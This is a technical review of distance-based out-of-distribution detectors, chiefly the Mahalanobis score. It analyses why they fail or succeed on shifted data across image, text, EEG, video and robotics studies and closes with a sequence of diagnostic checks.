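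The strongest reply is that the fourth premise applies to every possible detector. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that any score that gives different inputs the same value does no better than chance on some OOD distributions, even if it uses the exact ID density. For example, if we move every ID embedding onto a single line running out from the mean, without changing its Mahalanobis distance from the mean, the moved embeddings look nothing like the originals but have exactly the same scores, so the AUROC is 0.5. A score that detects this change would still miss others.

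If no detector can catch every shift, missing some shifts doesn't by itself show that an approach is misguided. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that researchers have to specify which OOD distributions matter before comparing detectors. Li and colleagues want methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution, but this too requires an assumption about that other distribution.

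Detection becomes possible under suitable assumptions. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that a detector can get as close to perfect as desired with enough ID examples if the ID and OOD regions are more than a known distance τ apart. Their procedure then amounts to a nearest-neighbour detector that accepts every input within τ of a stored example. Separate regions alone aren't enough, but the paper also proves similar results for separate regions with smooth densities. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, likewise find that the conditions behind some of their own impossibility theorems may not hold in practice.

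These guarantees are less reassuring in high dimension because the nearest-neighbour procedure needs stored examples within τ of almost every ID input, and the number required can grow exponentially with the dimension of the data. The guarantees also assume a gap in the embedding, and there is none if the dogs' embeddings overlap with the cats'.

These detectors also have practical advantages. They work with an existing network, don't reduce its accuracy and need no OOD data in advance (*One Model, Many Behaviors*, 2026). A detector that catches most of the shifts an operator is likely to meet is worth having even if it misses others.

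The reply rebuts the claim that distance-based detection is misguided in principle. It doesn't answer the third premise, because the impossibility theorem doesn't explain why a network gives dogs and cats the same embedding. That failure comes from how the network was trained, and a network trained on more varied categories might avoid it. The reply also doesn't show that any particular detector works on common shifts, which can only be established by testing on those shifts.

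## Measured failures and successes on shifted data

The mechanisms described so far predict different patterns of results. Too few examples should harm the Mahalanobis score but not a nearest-neighbour score. Dilution should bring both scores close to chance but not below it, while a smaller spread among the OOD embeddings should push both below chance. Recent studies of skin images, text, brain recordings, surveillance video and robots report enough detail to check which pattern occurs.

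### Reversals in 16 and in nine dimensions

Tran tested 13 networks with 16-dimensional embeddings. Each test used 5,067 known skin-lesion images from the ISIC 2018 collection and 2,298 OOD images from the PAD-UFES-20 collection.

However, the networks had already been trained on images from the second collection, without their diagnoses. Training also penalised each network whenever its embeddings revealed which collection an image came from, which discouraged the networks from encoding the difference that the detectors later had to find.

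Every distance score fell below chance. Averaged over the 13 networks, the AUROC was 0.402 for the Mahalanobis score, 0.417 for the kernel density estimate, 0.418 for cosine distance to the nearest class mean, and 0.411 to 0.424 for nearest neighbours, depending on k. But supervised probes could still tell the collections apart, with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.75 for linear probes and about 0.81 for a random forest, which can also use nonlinear differences.

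A shortage of examples is an implausible cause of these results, because a 16-dimensional covariance has only 136 unknowns and the cosine and nearest-neighbour scores don't use a covariance at all. Unstable inversion isn't the cause either. Tran varied a training penalty that keeps lesion features separate from features of the image's context. As the penalty grew, the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest rose from 76 to 5,330 on average, but the Mahalanobis AUROC stayed between 0.39 and 0.41. Embedding length can't explain the reversal, because median lengths differed by no more than 5% and the cosine score ignores length.

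The results are consistent with OOD data that is slightly shifted and less spread out than the ID data. If each collection formed a single Gaussian cloud with the same covariance, a linear probe's AUROC of 0.74 would correspond to a whitened shift of about r = 0.9. In 16 dimensions, the dilution formula gives an AUROC of only 0.54 for that shift, and an OOD variance 5% below the ID variance would cancel the shift's effect. The median Mahalanobis score was lower for OOD images than for known images in all 13 networks. In the networks trained without the extra penalty, it was 8.6 for OOD images and 13.5 for known images.

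A uniformly smaller variance does not fully explain these scores. If the data were Gaussian, medians that far apart would give an AUROC of about 0.19, but the real scores overlap much more than that. Heavy tails are a likely reason. Mardia's kurtosis, a standard measure of tail weight, would be 288 for a 16-dimensional Gaussian, but its average at each penalty setting was between 680 and 790.

Tran also tested a conventional ResNet-50 with 2,048-dimensional embeddings. Its five distance scores averaged an AUROC of 0.828 on the same two collections, and a linear probe reached 0.998. The detectors worked much better with 128 times as many dimensions, so high dimension is an unlikely explanation for the failure. The comparison can't prove that adversarial training caused the failure, because it includes only one ResNet-50 and the two kinds of network also differ in architecture and training.

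Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, found a similar reversal with language models. The study describes each text by nine numbers that summarise how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. It fits one mean and covariance to 200–250 ordinary texts and uses them to compute a Mahalanobis distance. The main model was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model.

Text length can make such a detector look much better than it is. On spam messages, another score that Saghir tested had an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the normal and spam messages had similar lengths. All results below come from length-matched texts that were not used to choose the features.

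| OOD texts | Mahalanobis distance | Labelled linear classifier, same features |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic conversations (ToxicChat) | 0.457 | 0.656 |
| Hate speech | 0.444 | 0.644 |
| Ironic tweets | 0.435 | 0.614 |
| Toxic comments (Civil Comments) | 0.467 | 0.555 |
| Spam | 0.742 | – |

To find the cause, Saghir split the average squared distance of a group into two parts. Let μ and Σ be the fitted mean and covariance, and let ν and C be the mean and covariance of the group. The average is then

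$$(\nu-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\nu-\mu)+\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}C)$$

The first term measures how far the group's centre lies from the known data, and the second measures the group's spread. In the Gaussian examples of the previous section, these terms were r² and cd, but the split holds for any distribution. The toxic and hateful texts had a centre farther from the known data than normal texts did, but their spread was so much smaller that their average was still lower.

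Saghir then tested the role of spread directly by moving the OOD points relative to their own centre until their spread matched that of the in-distribution points. On ToxicChat and hate speech, where the points moved outward, the AUROC rose from 0.457 to 0.572 and from 0.444 to 0.545 respectively. Spam started with the larger spread, and equalising it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. The difference in spread had therefore helped detection on spam and harmed it on the other two datasets. The procedure requires labelled OOD texts, so it can identify a cause of failure but can't repair a detector.

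Flagging unusually low distances as well as high ones would not have helped much, because the distance had discarded most of the information in the nine features. Even a flexible classifier trained on labelled examples to use the distance reached AUROCs of only 0.537 and 0.547 on the first two datasets.

The reversals are modest. The uncertainty interval for ToxicChat includes 0.5, and in ten earlier tests on other data, Saghir found five results clearly above chance and none clearly below it. But the reversals occurred with nine features and more than 20 examples per feature, so neither high dimension nor a poor covariance estimate can be the main cause.

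### Ordinary language-model embeddings

*AP-OOD* (2026) reports results with the 768-dimensional internal embeddings of the language model Pythia-160M. The known data were the Pile, the large and varied text collection that the model was trained on. The table gives the AUROC for three of the five OOD sources and the average over all five. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts a text. The last column gives results for the study's own detector, which uses attention pooling to combine the embeddings of a text's tokens (words or parts of words).

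| OOD texts | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours | Perplexity | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4Chan posts | 0.353 | 0.393 | 0.651 | 0.880 |
| Reports | 0.547 | 0.594 | 0.483 | 0.681 |
| Twitter posts | 0.979 | 0.815 | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| Average of five sources | 0.678 | 0.653 | 0.776 | 0.867 |

The Mahalanobis score ranked Twitter posts almost perfectly and 4Chan posts backwards, with the same model and the same known data. Both cases had the same number of dimensions and examples, so neither number can explain the difference on its own. Nearest neighbours also ranked 4Chan posts backwards, which suggests that the covariance is not the cause. The attention-pooling detector reached 0.880 on those posts, so the model does respond to what makes them different. A smaller spread among the 4Chan embeddings would produce this pattern, but the scores alone can't confirm it.

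On texts about Covid, the Mahalanobis score had a respectable AUROC of 0.755, but its false-positive rate at the usual 95% setting was 98%.

### Opposite results from one EEG detector

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) used two clinical collections, TUAB (more than 2,300 participants) and CAUEEG (1,122 participants). They trained one classifier per collection on two-second segments, using 64 filters, which gave a 64-dimensional embedding. They fitted the class means and tied covariance on a separate validation set.

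The out-of-distribution data are test recordings altered in ways that could happen by accident in a clinic, such as using the wrong sampling rate, swapping electrodes, measuring voltages against a different reference electrode, or applying the wrong filter. A high-pass filter removes slow waves, and a low-pass filter removes fast ones. The table compares the Mahalanobis score with the energy score, which flags an input when the same classifier's outputs, before conversion to probabilities, are unusually small.

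| Change to the signal | Mahalanobis, TUAB | Mahalanobis, CAUEEG | Energy, TUAB | Energy, CAUEEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling rate doubled | 0.654 | 0.640 | 0.451 | 0.531 |
| All channels shuffled | 0.775 | 0.799 | 0.391 | 0.483 |
| New reference electrode (Cz) | 0.851 | 0.925 | 0.435 | 0.230 |
| High-pass filter, 4 Hz | 0.321 | 0.252 | 0.603 | 0.685 |
| High-pass filter, 8 Hz | 0.285 | 0.153 | 0.684 | 0.792 |
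| Low-pass filter, 15 Hz | 0.541 | 0.519 | 0.536 | 0.564 |

On TUAB, the Mahalanobis score beat all four scores based on the classifier's outputs for every change of sampling rate, channel order and reference. On CAUEEG, one of the four slightly beat it at two of the sampling rates. But under high-pass filtering, the Mahalanobis score was far below chance, and it got worse as the filter removed more of the signal.

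For each collection, the same fitted covariance produced both the best and the worst results, so the number of dimensions or examples can't explain the reversal. Missing information can't explain it either, because on CAUEEG the energy score detected the 8 Hz filter with an AUROC of 0.792, compared with 0.153 for the Mahalanobis score.

Embedding length is a likely cause. Slow waves carry much of an EEG's power, so removing them should weaken the network's activations and shorten the embedding. A short embedding tends to get a low Mahalanobis score, as Müller and Hein found with images. It also produces small classifier outputs, which the energy score flags as shifted. Changing the reference electrode moved both scores in the opposite direction, as longer embeddings would. Bomatter and Gouk did not report lengths, so this remains a conjecture, but normalising the embeddings would test it.

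The low-pass filter caused a different failure, in which all the scores from the classifier were near chance. A generative model trained on the raw signal, however, detected the 15 Hz filter with an AUROC of 0.99. The classifier may have learned to ignore fast waves, just as a network trained on cats, airplanes and trucks had little need to learn what distinguishes dogs, but only a probe on the embeddings could confirm this.

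A two-sided test can also work on real data, as the low-pass filter results show. On TUAB, the generative model gave filtered recordings higher likelihoods than normal ones, so the AUROC was only 0.016. Flagging both unusually high and unusually low likelihoods raised it to 0.975. The same change did little for the 4 Hz high-pass filter, where the AUROC was 0.510.

Missed shifts of this kind affect patients. Adding recordings with the doubled sampling rate lowered the TUAB classifier's accuracy from 80.5% to 67.5%, and the Mahalanobis score detected that change with an AUROC of only 0.654.

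### When the known data come from the wrong scene or task

In Rashidi's surveillance study, a detector trained only on normal footage has to find unusual frames, such as a cyclist on a footpath. When the test footage comes from a new camera, both the normal and the unusual frames differ from the training footage. The AUROC compares these two groups within the new scene, so it doesn't measure whether the detector can detect the change of camera.

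Rashidi compared a Mahalanobis score, with one Gaussian and a shrinkage covariance, against nearest-neighbour distance. The test used 24,534 test frames from three datasets and four pretrained networks whose standard embeddings have 384 to 2,048 dimensions. AUROC fell by almost the same amount for both scores between the same-dataset and cross-dataset tests, from 0.704 to 0.497 for the Mahalanobis score and from 0.707 to 0.505 for nearest-neighbour distance.

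The matching drops in performance suggest that the features are at fault, because the two detectors have little else in common. The nearest-neighbour detector doesn't assume a Gaussian shape or invert a covariance matrix, so it should have kept more of its performance if either of those had caused the failure. Differences in embedding length can't explain the drops either, because every embedding had length one. Both detectors use an embedding in which the background strongly affects distance, so a frame's distance from the old footage mostly reflects the change of scene.

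A nearest-neighbour detector using embeddings from the network DINOv2 reached an AUROC of 0.901 on the Ped2 dataset after learning from Ped2's own normal footage, but only 0.570 after learning from another dataset, Avenue. The test frames and their embeddings were identical in both cases. The embeddings therefore contain the difference between normal and unusual frames, but footage from another scene is the wrong reference for finding it. This qualifies Rashidi's conclusion that the fault lies in the representation and not in how the detector uses it.

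In a larger test with a fourth dataset, the nearest-neighbour detector raised a median of 32,456 false alarms per hour on new scenes, at a threshold that catches 90% of unusual frames. An hour of video at ten frames per second has 36,000 frames, so the detector flagged about 90% of normal frames, as a random score would. Even on familiar scenes, the median was 26,406. All four networks were at chance on new scenes, with average AUROCs from 0.490 to 0.511. DINOv2 had the largest drop between familiar and new scenes because it started from the highest score, so the drop doesn't show that stronger networks transfer worse.

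The same problem arises when robots attempt new tasks. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) tested failure detectors on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The detector must recognise failing attempts at new tasks without mistaking novelty for failure. The Mahalanobis score is the distance to embeddings from successful attempts minus the distance to embeddings from failed ones, so it needs examples of failure, unlike the other detectors here.

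On tasks seen during fitting, this score averaged an AUROC of 0.803 over four simulated tests, close to the 0.823 of the best detector, a small trained network. In one test, which used the π0-FAST model, it beat every other method with 0.936. On new tasks its average fell to 0.675. Most of that drop came from a single test, in which it fell from 0.884 to 0.528. A cosine nearest-neighbour score fell less in the same test, from 0.902 to 0.713.

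The performance of the two kinds of detector did not drop together in this test, which suggests that the covariance contributed. Each robot's embeddings came from about 200 attempts at three tasks. Frames within an attempt resemble one another, and three tasks can't show how embeddings vary across tasks in general. The fitted variance could therefore be far too small in directions that change with the task, which would give any new task a large and erratic score. This explanation is only plausible, because each robot had just one unseen task per split.

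### Where Mahalanobis distance works on robots

*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest recent recommendation for a Mahalanobis-distance detector. The paper tests two vision-language-action models on six real manipulation tasks, with about 80 attempts for each model on each task. The detector needs no examples of failure. It fits a Gaussian to the embeddings of the robot's training demonstrations and raises an alarm when a new embedding's Mahalanobis distance from that Gaussian is large.

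These models produce a sequence of future movements, with an embedding for each step. Seligmann and colleagues fit a separate mean and covariance to each step and use the largest distance. The models also start from random noise, which adds variation unrelated to what the robot sees, so the detector always uses the same noise.

The reported metric is the area under the precision-recall curve, which averages precision (the share of alarms that are correct) across levels of sensitivity. A random detector's value equals the failure rate, so these figures can't be compared with AUROCs. The table compares the distance with two learned detectors applied to the same embeddings, with results averaged over the six tasks.

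| Detector | X-VLA model | π0.5 model | Preparation time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.72 | 70 minutes |
| Random network distillation | 0.92 | 0.73 | 153 minutes |
| Flow-matching density (logpZO) | 0.90 | 0.76 | 183 minutes |

Seligmann and colleagues call the distance "a good default" because it was about as accurate as the learned detectors and required no further training. Its results varied from 0.58 to 1.00 between tasks, so the researchers combine it with a second detector that flags when successive movement plans are inconsistent. They acknowledge that both detectors can miss failures in which the robot confidently stops or ignores its instruction, because neither its embeddings nor its movements then look unusual.

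Fitting one Gaussian to all the steps together made detection worse because the Gaussian had the wrong shape. On a kitchen task with X-VLA, the area under the precision-recall curve fell from 1.00 to 0.67.

The contrast with the tests on unseen tasks suggests that the method works here because the demonstrations cover the same task that the robot performs later. A successful attempt therefore stays close to the demonstrations, while a failing robot often ends up in situations that none of them contain.

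Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) report even better figures in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, but these are harder to trust. Their robot reads gauges in offices and industrial sites, and the detector classifies each video as a success, a known failure or OOD. They set the thresholds using 45 successful and 37 failed videos. The Mahalanobis score flagged all 53 OOD test videos at every threshold they tried. But they warn that the score was prone to overfitting the calibration videos and could reject valid successes that merely looked different. Shrinkage and dropping directions made the score more stable but removed the separation between normal and OOD videos.

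Other details of their results support the warning. With thresholds meant to accept 90%, 95% and 100% of the calibration videos, the reported accuracy on successes was exactly those percentages. The test set had 45 successes, so an accuracy of exactly 90% or 95% was impossible. These figures therefore appear to be the acceptance rates built into the thresholds, not results on new videos. The score also triggered alarms about six seconds before a human observer noticed a problem, in OOD videos that lasted about ten seconds.

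A detector that had memorised its calibration videos would behave the same way, accepting a fixed share of those videos and rejecting everything else almost immediately, including new successes. Catching every OOD video therefore doesn't show that a detector works well. Ho and colleagues preferred a score based on their model's error in predicting the next frame. This score classified about 91% of the videos in each group correctly and doesn't require inverting a covariance matrix.

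### Image benchmarks and a broad comparison

Mahalanobis distance still performs clearly well on ordinary image benchmarks. For one ImageNet network, Kim and Yoon report an average AUROC of 0.871 for the plain Mahalanobis score over five OOD datasets, compared with 0.810 for the classifier's top probability. Its AUROC ranged from 0.714 on SSB-Hard to 0.960 on photographs of plants and animals. Normalising the embeddings raised the average by less than 0.01.

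With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the plain score averaged an AUROC of 0.881 over six OOD datasets. Normalising raised this to 0.908 and cut the average FPR95 from 66.5% to 49.6%. On one dataset, the plain score had an AUROC of 0.866 but an FPR95 of 98.4%, and normalising reduced that FPR95 to 28.7%.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, looked for a rule for predicting which detector will suit a network. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four sets of small images and grouped the OOD datasets into near, middle and far. They ranked the detectors with measures that also count the classifier's mistakes, so their results can't be converted to AUROCs.

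No family of detectors performed best in every setting. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between the classifier's outputs did best on near-OOD data, and scores based on the geometry of the embeddings became more competitive as the shift grew. On fine-tuned transformers, the leading scores mostly measured how much of an embedding lies outside the main directions of the known data. Keeping only the strongest directions of the whole training set improved many scores on convolutional networks, while choosing directions separately for each predicted class worked better on transformers. This agrees with the earlier finding that the useful directions depend on the network.

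The best detector was partly predictable from how tightly each class's training embeddings cluster around their mean, how evenly the class means are spaced, and how closely those means align with the classifier's weights. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier learned a selection rule from one type of convolutional network (VGG-13) and applied it to another (ResNet-18) without any OOD data. Compared with always using the best single detector, the rule reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% to 80%. They did not test whether a rule learned on convolutional networks also works for transformers.

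### The studies side by side

The table gives AUROCs for the Mahalanobis score unless it names another measure. In the last column, "possibly" or "probably" marks a conjectured cause.

| Study | Embedding dimension | Examples | Shift | Result | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran, 13 networks | 16 | 5,067 known and 2,298 OOD test images | Second skin-image collection, merged with the first in training | 0.40 (kernel density 0.42) | Small remaining shift, outweighed by lower typical distances |
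| Tran, ResNet-50 | 2,048 | Same collections, one network | Same, without adversarial training | 0.83, average of five distance scores | Success, probably because training had not merged the collections |
| Saghir | 9 | 200–250 reference texts | Toxic, hateful and ironic texts | 0.44–0.47 | Smaller spread of the OOD texts |
| *AP-OOD* | 768 | Five training runs | Text from five other sources | 0.35–0.98 | Possibly a smaller spread where the ranking reverses |
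| Bomatter and Gouk | 64 | Over 1,100 participants per collection | High-pass filter, 4 Hz | 0.32 and 0.25 | Probably shorter embeddings |
| Bomatter and Gouk | 64 | Same | New reference electrode (Cz) | 0.85 and 0.93 | Success, possibly because embeddings became longer |
| Rashidi | 384–2,048 | 24,534 test frames | New camera scene | 0.70, falling to 0.50 | Features dominated by the scene, with the wrong footage as reference |
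| Gu and colleagues | Last hidden layer | About 200 attempts per fit | New robot tasks | 0.80, falling to 0.67 | Possibly a covariance fitted to too few tasks |
| Seligmann and colleagues | Last hidden layer, one Gaussian per step | About 80 test attempts per task and model | Failures on a familiar task | Precision-recall area 0.91 and 0.72 | Success, probably because demonstrations cover the task |
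| Ho and colleagues | Compressed video frames | 82 calibration and 53 OOD videos | Glare, shadow and blur | 100% of OOD videos flagged | Probably overfitting to the calibration videos |
| Kim and Yoon | 512 | 50,000 training images | Six image datasets, CIFAR-10 known | 0.88 | Success, improved by removing the effect of length |

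## How to tell which failure has occurred

You can't tell from an AUROC alone why a detector failed, which is why many of the causes suggested above are conjectures. A few extra measurements can usually narrow them down. The first thing to check is the test data, because a mistake there can produce a low AUROC even when the detector works.

### A familiar class labelled as unfamiliar

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) traced one collapse to such a mistake. The network classified scanned documents from the Tobacco collection, and the detector was supposed to flag memos. The detector computed a Mahalanobis score from 77 numbers that describe how the embedding changes when random parts of the network are switched off. Its AUROC averaged 0.326 over five training runs, but a linear probe on the same 77 numbers reached 1.000 in every run. On the ordinary embeddings, the Mahalanobis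 score had an AUROC of 0.555 and nearest neighbours had 0.634.

The network had been trained on memos, and those memos were among the data used to fit the detector, so the detector correctly treated memos as familiar. When Balachandran deleted the memos, retrained the network and refitted the detector, the AUROC rose to 0.911. On the ordinary embeddings, it rose to 0.937 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.924 for nearest neighbours. Replacing the memos with advertisements, which were not in the original network's training data, gave an AUROC of 0.936 without retraining.

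A leak like this explains an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.326. Suppose we fit one detector to ten equally large classes and test each class in turn against the other nine. Any comparison between two classes that raises one's AUROC lowers the other's by the same amount, so the ten AUROCs average exactly 0.5, with compact classes below that and spread-out classes above it. The memos were probably more compact than the average category.

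### The leak fingerprint

A probe easily separates a class that the network learned to recognise in training, but a detector fitted to that class separates it poorly. Balachandran uses this contrast to flag a suspected leak when the probe's AUROC is at least 0.95 and the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores is below 0.65.

To test the rule, Balachandran fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, giving four networks. The leaked "OOD" data were single CIFAR-10 classes or groups of five CIFAR-100 classes.

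| OOD data | Settings | Probe AUROC | Better detector's AUROC | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained class, included in the fit | 20 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.25–0.78 | 18 |
| Same class, removed from the fit | 20 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.81–1.00 | 0 |
| Different dataset | 12 | 0.94–1.00 | 0.64–1.00 | 1 |

The rule caught 18 of 20 leaks and passed 31 of 32 clean settings. Both misses were the CIFAR-10 cats, which scored as fairly unusual even when the detector had been fitted to them. The false alarm came from the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The probe's AUROC was 0.953 and the better detector's was 0.635, so both were close to the thresholds. This pair is hard even without a leak because CIFAR-100's categories include many of the same kinds of things as CIFAR-10's. The 52 settings come from only four networks, so they are weaker evidence than 52 independent tests would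 be.

The first two rows form a matched test because they use the same network and class and differ only in the data used to fit the detector. Removing the class from that data raised the better detector's AUROC above 0.8 in all 20 cases. This is stronger evidence of a leak than the fixed thresholds provide, and it doesn't require retraining the network. With the 77 numbers, however, the rule still flagged three of five classes after their removal, so the matched test should use ordinary embeddings.

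On ordinary embeddings, however, the rule flagged the original memo leak in only two of five runs, so a pass doesn't rule out a leak. Dilution can also trigger the rule. With 1,024 directions and a shift of four standard deviations along one of them, the Mahalanobis score has an AUROC of about 0.60, while an ideal linear probe reaches 0.998. A flag is a reason to inspect the fitting data. If those data have labels, searching the labels for the supposedly unfamiliar class is quicker than any statistical test.

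A detector can also perform poorly because the new class is hard to distinguish. Balachandran trained a text network on newsgroup posts without the group about Mac hardware, then used that group as OOD data. The AUROC was 0.514 for the Mahalanobis score and 0.571 for nearest neighbours, but the probe reached only 0.910. The rule correctly did not flag this case.

Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, studied class overlap, a related problem that occurs even when the fit excludes the OOD class. They held out each class of a dataset in turn and measured how often an image's nearest neighbours belonged to other classes. In CIFAR-10 pixels, 76% of neighbours did, and 43% of the AUROCs were below 0.5. In pixels of Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the figures were 24% and 3%. Reversing the score wouldn't help on CIFAR-10, because the correct direction depends on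 which class is held out. When Balachandran applied this neighbour measure to the 52 settings, it separated leaks from clean cases with an AUROC of only 0.52. A leaked class can form a separate cluster, so overlap and leakage need different tests.

### Whitening and a retracted correlation

Even after the correction, the detectors run on the 77 numbers performed worse than the probe. Balachandran attributes this to whitening. In four settings, the 10% of directions with the least variance accounted for at most 0.5% of the squared shift between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data before whitening, and 9% to 27% after it.

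After whitening, a tenth of the directions contributes a tenth of the noise. If those directions also hold 9% to 27% of the shift, they are about as informative as the average direction, or more so. These figures therefore don't show that whitening gives too much weight to noise. The directions would still harm detection if their variances were badly estimated.

In a second, more direct experiment, Balachandran gradually replaced the fitted covariance with a multiple of the identity, which turns the Mahalanobis score into Euclidean distance. Full replacement improved the AUROC in four of six settings, by up to 0.08, and lowered it in the other two. For a network trained on film reviews, the AUROC rose from 0.868 to 0.908 on newsgroup posts but fell from 0.838 to 0.808 on MNLI sentence pairs. Both results used the same known data and hence the same fitted covariance, so no property of that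 covariance, including its condition number (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest), can predict whether whitening will help on a particular OOD dataset.

Balachandran also retracts an earlier claim that the gap between probe and detector grows as OOD data get closer to the known data. The claim rested on a correlation of −0.79 over nine pairs of datasets. But closeness was measured by the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score, which also helped determine the gap, so the two were bound to be related. When closeness was measured with a separate network not used for detection, the correlation was −0.035.

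### Familiar objects in the OOD test set

The opposite mistake is to include familiar objects in the OOD test data. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets then commonly used with ImageNet. They found ImageNet objects in 59.5% of the images from Places, a collection of scenes, and in 57.0% of those from Species, a collection of animals, plants and fungi. Some categories overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. Other objects appeared by chance, such as a zebra in a set of striped textures. *COSTARR* (2025) later found the same kind of overlap in Places.

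Suppose a share p of the OOD test set contains familiar objects, and those images score like ordinary ID images. A detector that is perfect on the remaining images still accepts 95% of the contaminated ones, so its FPR95 is 0.95p and its AUROC is 1 − p/2. For Places, where p is about 0.6, that means an FPR95 of 57% and an AUROC of 0.70. This kind of contamination can lower a good AUROC towards 0.5 but not below it.

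Cleaning the samples lowered the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 by 33.2 points on Species and 26.3 points on Places, compared with 25.6 and 19.6 points for the classifier's top probability. The contamination had therefore hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of NINCO's 5,879 images by hand before releasing it as a replacement.

Hand-picked images can also cause problems. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, warn that images from other sources may differ from ImageNet in style as well as content, which a detector can exploit. They drew their own test set from ImageNet's larger parent collection to reduce such differences. *ICONIC-444* (2026) adds that pretrained networks may already have seen similar images, which inflates the results.

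The most recent correction concerns the in-distribution images. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, examined 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any category. They confirmed that 655 show something outside ImageNet's thousand categories and that 962 contain an ImageNet object, while 980 remain unclear. Those 655 are only 1.3% of the validation set, so they barely affect most published results.

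The 655 images are an unusually hard test set, though, because people had already mistaken each of them for an ImageNet category. For the network EVA02-L, the best of 21 detectors had an FPR95 of 65.0% on them, compared with 16.9% on NINCO.

On the full Places set, the best detector for EVA02-L had an FPR95 of 25.3%, far below the 57% estimated above. If about 59.5% of the images contain familiar objects, the detector must have rejected more than half of those that do, and the benchmark counts each of these rejections as a success. Contamination can therefore also improve the score of a detector that overlooks familiar objects in the background.

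### Density-ratio weights that collapsed

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) reports a collapse that looks similar but affects a different quantity. The study covers four classifiers that judge whether a prompt to a language model is harmful. After an alarm, the system tries to correct its outputs with conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of labels meant to include the right one 90% of the time. The system uses 300 old labeled examples to set the threshold for including a label.

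If the new prompts come from a different distribution, some old examples are more relevant than others, so the method weights each old example by the density of the new data at its embedding divided by the density of the old data there. Leong estimated these density ratios with a logistic regression trained to tell old embeddings from new ones, and limited each weight to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old from new perfectly. It gave every old example a probability near zero of being new, so all 300 weights fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were equal, they didn't distinguish relevant examples from irrelevant ones, and the correction had almost no effect.

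The estimate that collapsed was thus a set of weights on old examples. These weights require a sample of the new data and don't rank new inputs. A Mahalanobis or kernel density score does rank new inputs, and it is fitted only to known data. An outlier detector could still work well on the same embeddings, though both weighting and outlier detection can fail when there are too few examples for the number of dimensions.

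A control without any shift shows which failure has occurred. Leong randomly divided embeddings from one source into groups of 300 and 200 and trained the same regression to tell them apart. In 768 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate 500 points in general position however we label them. For the classifier Text-Moderation, the regression was 94% accurate on its training examples, but its AUROC on held-out examples was 0.53. About 30% of the weights fell to the minimum, so the collapse was partial. For DeBERTa, a classifier with the same architecture and dimension, none did. Leong did not run the control on the two larger classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma.

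Projecting the embeddings onto their 32 directions of largest variance made the weights vary again for both larger classifiers. On a set of real jailbreak prompts, the share of label sets that included the right label rose from 0.555 to 0.885 for Llama Guard and from 0.690 to 0.895 for ShieldGemma. With 64 directions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128 both classifiers' weights did. Leong measured this recovery on only one kind of shift, in which all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so the mix of labels changed too. Leong also didn't measure the size of the label sets, and a set that contains both labels always includes the right one.

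### A sequence of checks

The first four checks below need only familiar data. The last three also need labelled OOD examples.

1. Compare the scores of the fitted examples with those of held-out ID examples. If the averages are about d and d/(1 − d/n), estimation error explains the gap. If the gap is larger and also appears in Euclidean distance to the class means, the network's training probably contributed to it.
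2. Compute d/n and the condition number. Below a d/n of about 0.05, estimation error costs little AUROC. Near 1, the covariance needs shrinkage or fewer directions. A large condition number matters mainly for rounding. Double precision keeps about 16 digits, so a condition number of 10¹² leaves about four. It is a poor guide to AUROC, as Tran's networks showed when it rose 70-fold with almost no effect.
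3. Correlate the held-out scores with embedding length. If the correlation is strong, normalise the embeddings and refit. The correlation shows that length influences the score, but only OOD examples can show whether this helps or harms detection.
4. Run a no-shift control. Split the held-out ID data at random, call one half "OOD" and repeat the whole evaluation, including any probe. With 500 examples in each half, the detector's AUROC should usually fall between 0.46 and 0.54. A value well outside that range points to an error, such as fitted examples in one half. If a probe does well here, it is probably being scored on its own training examples.
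5. Train a linear probe and score it on held-out examples. If the AUROC is low, try a nonlinear probe and more examples. If the probe is nearly perfect and the detector is weak, look for a leak and refit without the suspect class.
6. Recompute the score with only the strongest k eigen-directions, then only the weakest k, for several values of k. If the AUROC peaks well below k = d, the extra directions are doing harm. To tell dilution from estimation error, refit the full score with fewer examples, since dilution doesn't depend on n. If the AUROC is below 0.5, compare the spread of the OOD embeddings with that of the ID embeddings.
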